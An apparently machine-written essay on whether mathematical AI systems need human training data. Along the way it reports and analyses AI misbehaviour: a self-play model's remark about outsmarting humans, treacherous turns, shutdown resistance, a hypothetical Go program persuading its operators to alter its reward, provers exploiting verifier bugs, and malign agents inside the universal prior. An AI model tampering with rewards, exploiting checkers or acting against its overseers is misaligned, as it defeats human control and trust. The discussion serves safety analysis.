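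*OProver* (2026) describes a collection of about 1.5 million Lean statements and 5 million verified proofs, partly based on problems from web pages and code repositories. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports training on formalised textbooks, including volumes from the *Graduate Texts in Mathematics* series. In both cases, people chose much of what the prover practised on.

### What "zero data" leaves out

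Language models that solve mathematical problems often train by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. This removes the need for human solutions, but people still have to collect the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the collected questions too, and reports that its system trained entirely without external data.

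One language model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number, so that the input 4, 1, 3 gives the output 3. The model might have to do any of the following:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program return 3
- write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description

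Running the code shows whether an answer is correct. The model earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. Its reward for setting a task depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts in which it solves that task:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and a task it solves in four of eight gets 0.5. Tasks it always or never solves get nothing. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

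The best version of Absolute Zero with 7 billion parameters, trained on tasks it set itself, averaged 50.4 per cent on tests of coding and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier system of that size, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by humans. But the two systems started from different models. When Absolute Zero started from the same model as the earlier system, it averaged about 46.8 per cent, 1.8 points below that system. Self-set tasks were therefore roughly as useful as a large set of human ones.

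They did not replace pretraining. The algorithm's first requirement is a pretrained language model, and the choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Starting model | Size, in billions of adjustable numbers | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 | 40.1 | 53.3 |

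The same procedure left Llama, a model from Meta, far behind a Qwen model less than half its size. Most of the final score was present before training on self-set tasks began. Kripner and Straka report that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as AlphaProof. "Zero data" is accurate only for the training that Zhao and colleagues added. The same applies to the self-play prover STP and to AlphaEvolve, which also start from models trained on human text.

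Zhao and colleagues also report that the version built on Llama occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". In their example, the model writes, while designing a difficult task, that its aim is to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

Nothing in the rewards refers to humans. The model was rewarded for setting tasks that it usually failed to solve itself, so the training encouraged it to baffle only a copy of itself. The idea of outsmarting people must have come from the pretraining text, perhaps with some encouragement from the researchers' instructions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward, but it did not pressure the model to drop a remark that didn't lower its reward, so human content from pretraining can survive a later stage of training that adds none.

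The remark is much weaker evidence of a plan. A language model can repeat a boast from its training text without acting on it, and there is no sign that this one used any knowledge of people to design its tasks. Comparing how often Llama wrote such remarks before and after self-play would show whether the training made them more common.

### Mathematical ability in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading mathematical systems were general language models or depended on them. The change was already visible at the 2025 IMO, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. Harmonic notes that OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model and DeepMind a version of Gemini adapted for mathematics. Both systems wrote their solutions in ordinary language, and human judges marked them.

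Systems that produce Lean proofs also rely heavily on general models. *AI for Mathematics* describes Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code access to Lean and a search engine for theorems. The agent solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates in North America. Language models have also suggested arguments or counterexamples for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which systems such as Aristotle then turned into checked proofs. One result was a verified counterexample for Erdős problem 205.

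The same review judged in January 2026 that AI systems still lacked the depth of reasoning needed for research-level mathematics. Experts choose the questions in contests, so contests don't test whether a system can choose worthwhile questions itself. Since the review, however, general models have started to produce a lot of new mathematics, and OpenAI has published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model.

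Companies disclose little about how they train these models. The models all begin with pretraining on human text, which includes textbooks, problems and solutions. Companies usually also train their chatbots on people's ratings of answers. The table compares these models with the other systems. It lists only what each developer supplied separately, so "general text" may also contain problems and solutions.

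| System | Rules or axioms | Problem statements | Worked solutions | General text | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of each game | None | None | None | None |
| AlphaTensor | Rules of the tensor game | Matrix multiplication | None | None | None |
| Minimo | Axioms | None | None | None | None |
| TacticZero | HOL4 and its tactics | About 1,000 library theorems | None | None | None |
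| AlphaProof | Lean | About 1 million | 300,000 proof steps | 300 billion tokens, plus Gemini's training | None reported |
| Aristotle | Lean, geometry rules | A large collection | Written proofs for some problems | Pretrained language model | None reported |
| NanoProof | Lean | 96,967 | About 258,000 proof steps | 10 billion tokens | None |
| Absolute Zero | Python | One trivial example | None added | Pretrained language model | None added |
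| Leading general models | None needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Systems that use more human material can handle a wider range of mathematics. Those that use the least are superhuman at one game or one kind of problem, or prove elementary theorems. The systems that can handle almost any kind of competition mathematics have all learned from human text.

### Is human data necessary, or only cheaper?

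This pattern could mean that broad mathematics requires human data. Mathematicians have spent centuries learning which definitions and theorems are worthwhile, and their books and libraries record the results. Minimo, which had no such record, came to produce padded statements. If choosing good statements is the main obstacle, a prover with more computing power will produce more theorems but not better ones.

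Human data might instead be only the easiest way to start. It solves NanoProof's initial problem, that a prover can't learn from successful proofs until it has found some. Once some attempts succeed, the prover can learn from practice against the checker instead. Minimo found its first proofs without human examples. There is also a precedent in Go, where AlphaGo Zero used no human games and surpassed earlier programs that had started from them.

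The comparison between provers is also very unequal, because AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements and Minimo on 1,000 conjectures in each domain. Nobody has given a prover that starts from axioms anything like AlphaProof's resources, and there is little commercial reason to try. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the Qwen model behind another open prover took about 2,000 times as much computing as their whole project. But that model is free to download, so a team that uses it pays nothing for its pretraining.

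A prover may also need some kinds of human data more than others. ABEL, an earlier prover, used only 244 formal statements in its reinforcement learning and performed about as well as the best systems of its time, according to *AI for Mathematics*. Absolute Zero used no human questions at that stage. Kripner and Straka added 64 million tokens of Lean code from public repositories and saw no improvement. Problem lists therefore look easier to replace than pretraining data.

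The tests also favour systems trained on human data. The IMO and the Putnam Competition consist of questions that people found interesting, and training on human mathematics exposes a system to the definitions and tricks those questions are likely to involve. A prover that had developed a different but equally deep body of mathematics could do badly in both contests.

On present evidence, using human data clearly takes fewer resources than doing without it, but it is unclear whether human data is necessary. The best reason to suspect that it is necessary is Minimo's difficulty in choosing good statements, because that problem doesn't obviously shrink with scale. But Minimo couldn't reuse its own theorems, so its difficulty may be due more to its design than to learning from axioms.

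Researchers could learn more by removing one kind of human data at a time. NanoProof would suit this, since its code and data are public and a full training run takes only a few days on a handful of chips. They could retrain it without the web text, or without the Mathlib proofs, and then add computing power to see whether its score recovered. If ten times the computing closed the gap, the missing data had mainly saved computing. If the gap stayed the same however much computing they added, the data had supplied something the system could not learn through practice.

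A larger experiment would give a prover like Minimo a growing library of its own theorems and a compute budget closer to AlphaProof's. It would mainly test whether the prover's later theorems helped other provers with problems it had never seen, as a few lemmas from Ota and colleagues' agent did. If the theorems became steadily more useful as the budget grew, that would support the view that human data only reduces the compute needed to get started. If the prover went back to producing padding despite the library, the case that human data is necessary would be much stronger.

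Training a prover only on mathematics written before 1900 would test whether a system needs people to keep supplying new ideas. If the prover arrived at definitions that mathematicians introduced later, that would show that a system can go beyond the human data it started with, but not that it could have started without that data.

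## Does a system trained without human data have no model of humans?

The strongest mathematical systems learned from human text, so they almost certainly contain models of humans, and what they learned from that text can survive later training that adds no human data. AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and Minimo used no human data. According to the argument from self-play, these three systems contain no model of humans and would gain nothing from one. Information theory strongly supports something close to the first claim. Whether the second is true depends on a system's goals and its contact with the outside world.

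### How much can self-play teach a network about people?

When a program learns only from its own games, everything in the trained network comes from what people supplied, such as the rules, the code and the settings, and from the random numbers the program uses to set up the network and vary its play.

Let $X$ stand for facts about people that could have been otherwise, such as which languages they speak and how often they blunder when tired. Let $D$ be the human-derived input, $S$ the random numbers and $W$ the trained network. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that a calculation cannot add information about anything outside its inputs. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a car, for example, but it cannot recover a number plate that the camera never captured. In symbols, where $I$ is mutual information:

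$$I(X;W)\ \le\ I(X;D,S)\ =\ I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D)$$

$$I(X;S\mid D)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X;W)\ \le\ I(X;D)\ \le\ H(D).$$

The first line applies the theorem, then splits the information about people into the part contained in the human-derived input and any extra part added by the random numbers. The second line assumes that the random numbers are independent of people and of everything people supplied, so the extra part is zero. $H(D)$ is the entropy of the input, which is at most the number of bits needed to store it.

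This bound does not include AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games. The program calculated them from $D$ and $S$, so they add no information about people.

The rules of a board game can fit in a short program of about 4 kilobytes, or 32,000 bits. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 580 trillion bits, 18 billion times as much as the rules. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can't store all of that, but it can hold up to 112 billion bits, 3.5 million times the size of the rules.

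Both figures are upper bounds, and the true amounts of information about people are lower. The bound for the board game is not very reassuring by itself, because 4 kilobytes can hold more than 600 words of English, which could include some useful advice on deceiving people. It is reassuring for AlphaZero because the system's input is both small and almost entirely about the game.

The full input includes the training code and the software that runs it as well as the rules, but only the parts that affect the calculation matter. For example, a code comment about a colleague contains information about people, but comments don't run, so that information cannot reach the network.

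### Side channels

The bound holds only if $D$ includes everything that reached the system. In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant imagined an AI learning from people who follow a strict procedure, so that it would learn the procedure and little about the people. Donald Hobson, another participant, objected that there would be side channels, or unintended routes for information. If the people were solving equations, their work might also show which steps they find tedious and where they tend to make mistakes. Garrabrant accepted that such channels exist in theory, but thought a system might achieve something great before they caused trouble.

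Self-play has fewer side channels because no humans take part in the games, but it still has some. A programmer who seeds the random number generator with a favourite number breaks the assumption of independence, although a 64-bit seed can add at most 64 bits of information. AlphaDev's score depended partly on how fast its programs ran on real chips, so hardware measurements entered its training. When a system trains on many machines at once, the order in which games finish may depend on what else those machines are doing, and therefore on the people using them. These influences would not help a system predict anyone's behaviour, but a list of its rules and settings would omit them.

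Selection by the developers matters more. Suppose they train $k$ versions of a system and keep one. Their choice can add at most $\log_2 k$ bits to the bound, so picking the best of 1,000 versions adds about 10 bits. This gives a rough measure of a claim in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that rejecting and debugging bad systems is a weaker pressure than optimisation inside the system. If the system instead trains on a million yes-or-no ratings of its outputs, the ratings can add up to a million bits. (Ratings of its reasoning as well as its results would add still more.)

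But counting bits doesn't show which facts a system has learned or how dangerous they are. Ten bits about the developers' judgement could do more harm than thousands about a board, especially if the developers keep the version whose outputs look best to them.

### What problems reveal about the people who set them

Even with no side channels, the input can contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant call this an implicit human model. For example, it is hard to specify a transit system without some model of the people who will use it. Abstract puzzles also carry information about their designers, especially if the designers adapted them to represent human problems. If engineers turned the transit problem into a puzzle about points and lines, the penalty for each minute of waiting would reflect how much people dislike waiting.

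Kumar and Garrabrant also mention research by Shah and others on inferring preferences from the state of the world. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful to walk around it.

A very good reasoner might infer something similar from Go. The size of the board and the length of a game suggest that its players can keep track of a few hundred stones and are willing to play for a few hours. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to draw such conclusions, because they would not have improved its play.

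Practising on human-written problems, however, could reward a prover for modelling people to some extent, even if it never sees a human solution and Lean checks every proof. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have four and a half hours for three problems, so each problem must have a solution that a talented student can find in that time. Experienced contestants also expect every condition in a problem to matter, because setters rarely include useless ones. A prover that practised on a million competition problems could learn the same expectations and would solve more problems as a result.

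To test whether a prover has learned the habits of problem setters, researchers could add irrelevant conditions to problems. A prover that has learned these habits should waste more effort on the conditions than an equally strong prover that practised on randomly generated statements.

Such a model would be very narrow. Knowing that problem setters avoid useless conditions would not help a prover flatter or frighten anyone.

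### What a system could work out about agents in general

The bound covers only facts about people that could have been otherwise. It places no limit on what a system can deduce by logic.

Suppose two students separately calculate the thousandth digit of pi, and both get it right. Anyone who sees one answer can predict the other, yet the mutual information between them is zero because the digit has only one possible value. In standard information theory, every logical consequence counts as already known, however much work it takes to derive.

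Garrabrant suggested that the missing concept is something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody has invented yet. It would have to measure how much two reasoners share because they have reached the same conclusions. Hobson suggested measuring mutual information after taking physics and other background facts as given. This would rightly exclude the chess concepts that AlphaZero shares with grandmasters, such as the value of a queen, from its knowledge of people, because they follow from the rules. However, if the background included everything that follows from logic, the measure would also exclude general facts about how agents behave, some of which apply to people.

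In the simple poker case, a program can work out from the rules that one bet in three should be a bluff, which is also a fair prediction of what a strong human player will do. The program has learned something about skilled people without any information from them.

One participant in the 2021 discussion asked whether reasoning about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, counts as modelling humans. He worried that a system that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is scary, though less so than thinking about humans. Shah agreed that anyone who wanted to exclude the reasoning a system would need to turn against its overseer should probably exclude general reasoning about agents too.

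An attacker trained without human data would be at a serious disadvantage. It could deduce that an overseer has limited time, wants something from the system and may be able to switch it off, but not the overseer's language, fears or passwords, because those could have been different. Lacking a human model would therefore be a good defence against persuasion. It would be a weaker one against technical attacks, because a system might find a flaw in the software around it by trial and error, without knowing who wrote it.

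Garrabrant also worried that any system able to do something very powerful might have to think about agents. He was uncertain which parts of agency, if any, would appear in all such systems, and described this as a large gap in his understanding. AlphaTensor is some evidence that superhuman results don't always require thinking about agents, since its game has one player and no opponent to predict. But AlphaTensor solves a single kind of problem, so it provides little evidence about a system that has to plan a research programme and divide its effort among many tasks, which may involve modelling itself as an agent.

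### Would a more capable system learn about people anyway?

A system that knows nothing about people may later have a reason to learn about them. Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system built only for science and mathematics would be unlikely to carry out a treacherous turn, because that requires a model of its operators. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it can successfully act against its operators. He was much more worried about arbitrarily capable systems of this type. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly.

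Garrabrant did not dispute this. He wanted to use such systems for a limited period, for instance to develop technology that would make a safer approach possible, rather than keep making them more capable forever.

The step from goals to resources resembles a well-known argument about self-preservation, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell credits to Omohundro in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because a robot that has to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is switched off. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective. Russell also doubts that developers could seal a superintelligent system off from the world, since nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans.

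Shah's argument has several premises, and AlphaZero meets only one of them clearly.

| Premise | AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Its goals extend beyond the current task | Training rewards only the result of each game |
| More resources would help | More computing power would make it stronger |
| It can take actions that obtain resources | It can only choose legal moves |
| It can observe the outside world | It receives only positions, legal moves and results |
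| It can go on learning | Its network stops changing when training ends |

It is doubtful whether AlphaZero has goals even within the game. Russell (2019) discusses this question for the original AlphaGo in *Human Compatible*. When every move loses against perfect play, AlphaGo chooses more or less at random and does not set traps, because it plays as if its opponent will make no mistakes. When the best move is too hard to calculate, it sometimes makes errors that lose the game. Russell points out that a machine that only wanted to give its opponent an exciting game might behave exactly the same way. He prefers to describe AlphaGo as the product of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning. If it is unclear whether such a program wants to win at Go, there is even less reason to think it wants more computers.

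Premises about the outside world matter more, because a future system could easily have clearer goals. Russell explores them with an imaginary program called AlphaGo++. The real AlphaGo's world consists of 361 points, each empty or holding a stone. AlphaGo has no information about the computer it runs on or the code that decides who has won. AlphaGo++ is much more intelligent, and notices that the board doesn't explain what carries out its decisions or where its opponent's moves come from, among other things. It works out the laws of the computer it runs on and concludes that other entities must exist. It then places stones in patterns to see whether those entities can interpret them, develops a language of patterns, and persuades the entities to change its reward signal so that it always gets +1.

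Researchers call this last step wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when a reinforcement learning agent has a reason to tamper with its reward as a means to something else, which is called an instrumental goal. Russell concludes that a sufficiently capable version of AlphaGo that maximised its reward signal would inevitably wirehead. He says the real AlphaGo does not because its designers artificially separated it from its surroundings and because it isn't very intelligent.

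The story shows that a system ignorant of people need not stay that way, but the information bound makes parts of it harder to believe. AlphaGo++ could suspect, without any data, that somebody had built it. But to learn a language of patterns, it would need replies to the patterns it made, and ordinary self-play provides none. The rules alone determine the position after each move, whatever pattern the stones make, and the opponent's moves need no explanation beyond the fact that it is a copy of the program.

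Training would not reward looking for other explanations. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained only to predict game results and the moves its tree search chose, and a theory about programmers would have improved neither prediction.

Developers also respond to a program outside the games, though slowly, by looking at how it plays, changing the code and training it again. If AlphaGo++ could affect those changes and carry what it learned into the next version, it would have a two-way channel to people. AlphaZero had no such channel because each training run started again from random weights.

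The protection is also easy to remove. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so an opponent's move can carry up to about five bits, and their 40 moves in a game can carry about 200. If AlphaZero kept training while it played against people, their moves could supply more bits than 4 kilobytes of rules after about 160 games. Whether it kept that information would depend on whether doing so improved its results. The information would be of little use in ordinary chess but very useful in odds games.

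AlphaZero's ignorance of people therefore depends on both its task and how its designers connected it to the world. A theorem prover that can search the web or learn from its users' messages lacks most of what kept AlphaZero from learning about people, even if it works only on purely formal problems.

### Unlimited computing power

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described a more extreme case, in which a predictor starts with no human data but has unlimited computing power. It uses the universal prior, which predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs count most, and the predictor drops any program whose output conflicts with the data so far.

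Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which presents the same argument and uses another name for the universal prior, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which very simple rules for switching squares on and off can lead to rich outcomes. Christiano argues as follows:

1. Agents with preferences will probably appear in some of these simulated universes.
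2. Some of them will work out that their universe is simple, and that other civilisations may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They will look for the parts of their universe that a short program would most naturally read out as a sequence, and arrange for those parts to match the data that the other civilisations are trying to predict.
4. Once they have gained influence over the predictions, some will change them for their own purposes.

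Christiano thinks such agents could plausibly have an initial weight above one in a million or one in a billion, about what a single program of 20 or 30 bits would get. He considers that extremely high. If he is right, the predictor would contain detailed reasoning about its users even though nobody gave it human data.

A good objection to the third step is that the simulated agents can't see the program's output. They don't know which part of their universe it records or how it encodes that part, so they can't steer it precisely. Any attempt to interfere might also spoil the output's match with the data, and the predictor would then drop their universe.

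Even if the objection succeeds, the universal prior reveals a weakness in the information bound. Christiano notes that a program needs extra bits to pick out Earth from other planets, but surprisingly few. If there were $10^{22}$ planets, picking out one would take about 73 bits, while the rules of Go take 32,000. A reasoner that could run every simple universe might search for civilisations that had invented Go, and so reach a detailed model of the people who built it.

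The rules of Go may therefore contain enough information for a reasoner with unlimited computing power to identify their inventors. AlphaZero can't use this information because no physical computer could carry out the calculation. A real network is also far too small to hold a simulated civilisation, and training doesn't favour one when a few rules about stones predict the game better. The bound is most useful when combined with these practical limits, because by itself it can't show that an arbitrarily capable system would remain ignorant of people.

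### The pressure that formal domains do create

Self-play in a formal domain rewards whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier has a flaw, training reinforces exploiting the flaw as strongly as finding a correct solution, and sometimes more strongly. Suppose a prover makes a million attempts at very hard statements and finds 100 real proofs and 1,000 false ones that exploit a bug. About 91 per cent of the accepted proofs it trains on are false, so it mostly learns to exploit the bug. NanoProof's 12 false proofs came from a flaw of this kind.

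The verifier can also work perfectly while the formal statement of the problem is wrong. Suppose a problem asks for all whole numbers $n$ for which $n^2+1$ is divisible by 5. If the formal version accepts any correct description of the set, a prover can answer "the whole numbers $n$ for which $n^2+1$ is divisible by 5". That answer is true and easy to prove, but useless. The intended answer is that $n$ must leave a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 5. The formal version can also accidentally include two assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover that finds it can prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

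Mistakes like these come from people, or from programs that people wrote, so knowledge of people could help a system find them. A prover with information about which special cases programmers tend to forget could check those first. This creates some pressure to model humans, but probably not much, because trial and error also works, as it did for NanoProof, and a prover makes a huge number of attempts anyway.

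In formal domains, an audit is more independent if it uses a second checker that the system has never trained against. A system gradually adapts to the checker it trains against, so if that checker has flaws, its approval becomes weaker evidence. Kripner and Straka's separate check of finished proofs in Lean is an example of a more independent audit, though it would lose some of its independence if they repeatedly retrained the prover until its proofs passed.

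By the same reasoning, human inspection is stronger evidence when a system has trained without human data. It is especially valuable for checking the problem statement, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement expresses the intended question.

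## Why do people ask for proofs they can read?

Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, a person needs to read only the statement to know what has been proved. Mathematicians usually want to read the proof as well, because it can show why the statement is true.

The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. We can prove this by starting from 1 and checking that adding the next odd number, $2n+1$, to $n^2$ gives $(n+1)^2$. A proof checker can confirm this by rearranging symbols. Someone who draws $n^2$ as a square of dots can also see why it is true. The next square needs an extra row of $n$ dots, an extra column of $n$ dots and a corner dot, which makes $2n+1$ more. The logic is the same, but the drawing shows what odd numbers have to do with squares.

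For most of history, nobody could check a proof without following its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that convincing people a result was true therefore also meant explaining why. With computers, people can now establish that a result is true without explaining why.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needed five colours, and considered one with as few regions as possible. Their proof had two parts:

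1. Any such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions.
2. If a map contains one of these arrangements, there is a smaller map whose four-colouring can be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist.

A computer spent more than 1,000 hours on the second part, and nobody could repeat that work by hand.

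In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof, as mathematicians had always understood the word, must be surveyable, meaning that a competent mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Nobody had checked the proof of the four-color theorem in this way. Confidence in it depended partly on evidence that the computer and its program worked properly, so Tymoczko concluded that accepting it brought a kind of experiment into mathematics and changed the idea of proof.

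Tymoczko compared trusting the computer to trusting Simon, a genius in an imaginary community of Martian mathematicians. Simon proves so many results that the others begin to accept new ones just because he says so. Tymoczko thought the two kinds of trust had the same form, although people have better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians have to trust Simon.

Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Later events favour Teller on the question of truth. Appel and Haken's argument did contain a serious error, but it was in a part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, so readers no longer had to trust a program written specially for this problem.

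### Understanding as the aim

Gonthier's work did not make the theorem any easier to understand. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading geometer of the 20th century, argued that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

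Thurston supported this with examples from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved many results about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. His papers documented the theorems but did little to convey how he thought about them, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing the background and his ways of thinking, and many other mathematicians joined in.

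Two episodes from one career can't show how mathematics works in general, and people may have had other reasons to leave. But they suggest that a flood of correct results can discourage research if others don't learn how to produce similar ones.

Thurston also observed that people understand the same idea in different ways. One person thinks of a derivative as the slope of a curve, another as a speed, and another as the best straight-line approximation near a point. A student may understand one definition and be confused by another, even if the two are equivalent and a proof checker can use either.

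### Kepler's oranges and a 200-terabyte proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that 12 referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and could only say they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales started a project in 2003 to verify the proof formally, and finished it in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

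Tymoczko had held computer proofs to the standard of human checking and found that they failed it. In the Kepler case, experts tried hard to check a proof and could not reach a firm verdict, but the proof could be checked by machine. This strengthened the argument for formal verification without weakening Thurston's argument, since Hales wanted certainty and not a better explanation.

The next case came with almost no explanation. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. If we colour every positive whole number red or blue, can we avoid making any triple all one colour? In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that we can for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

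The first half is easy to check, because anyone can take their colouring and look for a triple of one colour. Proving the second half requires ruling out every possible colouring. Their program produced a proof of about 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked. People can follow the strategy behind the four-colour theorem even if they can't check every arrangement. In this proof, they can follow how the program divided up the cases, but nobody knows why the limit is 7,825 instead of, say, 9,000.

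Heule and Kullmann defended such proofs in *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), arguing that when people need to know whether a system is safe, being able to trust the answer matters more than understanding it. This argument seems right for a question like whether two trains can ever enter the same section of track. It is less convincing for the colouring problem, because nothing practical depends on the number 7,825.

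### Is a certificate enough?

One reason to rely on formal proofs is that nobody can check everything personally. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof takes up hundreds of pages. With a proof in Lean, a person would have to check only the much shorter statement, although according to the essay, a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

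Some faults in a statement are harder to spot than a question that a prover can answer by repeating it. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 101 and 103, differ by 2. Someone might formalise it as follows: for every $N$, there are two different primes $p$ and $q$, both greater than $N$, with

$$(p-q)^2\le 4.$$

This is correct on paper. But if $p$ and $q$ are natural numbers in Lean, subtraction stops at zero, so $101-997=0$. One can then prove the formal statement by taking any two primes greater than $N$ and calling the smaller one $p$, which makes the left side 0. The supposed twin prime conjecture now follows from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

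To catch this mistake, a reader has to know how Lean defines subtraction. Readers therefore have to check the definitions behind a statement as well as the statement itself. This is easy for a theorem about whole numbers but takes a lot of work for one about quantum fields.

A claimed Lean proof needs further checks even when its statement is correct. In December 2025, Lean users discussing open problems wanted standard files that would expose false claims of proof. Rute (2025) describes how such files could show that someone's code didn't compile, had changed the theorem or had assumed extra axioms.

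### The manuscripts of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, which took 88 hours to find that it can. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* notes that the paper had little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide.

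A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a reader who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no program has checked.

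On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI produced them by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that each result used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many but not all of the results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised ones could contain problems and promised to correct them.

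*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports three withdrawals for errors within days, all of manuscripts without Lean proofs. This fits the view that formal proofs are more reliable, but three out of 722 is not a useful estimate of the error rate, because people had read very little of the material by then.

Readability was a problem even when nobody had found a mistake. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. One of the most prominent manuscripts, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, was an exception because people had edited it to make it more readable. Those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

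OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group had asked AI companies to include formal proofs where possible and to disclose the model, instructions and computing time behind each result. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group did not vouch for the results and called publication only a first step towards human understanding. A more hostile group of mathematicians, which campaigns for human mathematics, described the release as a show of power instead of scholarship and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

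Three more results on the Clay Institute's problems followed by late November.

| Result | Formal proof | Written account | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Lean proof | 166 pages, which do not match the Lean proof | "Apparently" solved, according to the Clay Institute, but still to be reviewed |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | About 1 million lines | 1,147 pages, unpublished in mid-November | A committee of five physicists is satisfied |
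| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge) | 17 million lines | Four-page note | The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified it |
| Navier–Stokes, stronger version (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | Depends on an unreleased numerical certificate | 79 pages | Nobody outside the team has reported checking it |

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half of the Clay problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. The physicists on its committee checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. *Asking the Right Question* recommends this approach, in which people check the statement of the problem without fully understanding the proof.

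### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

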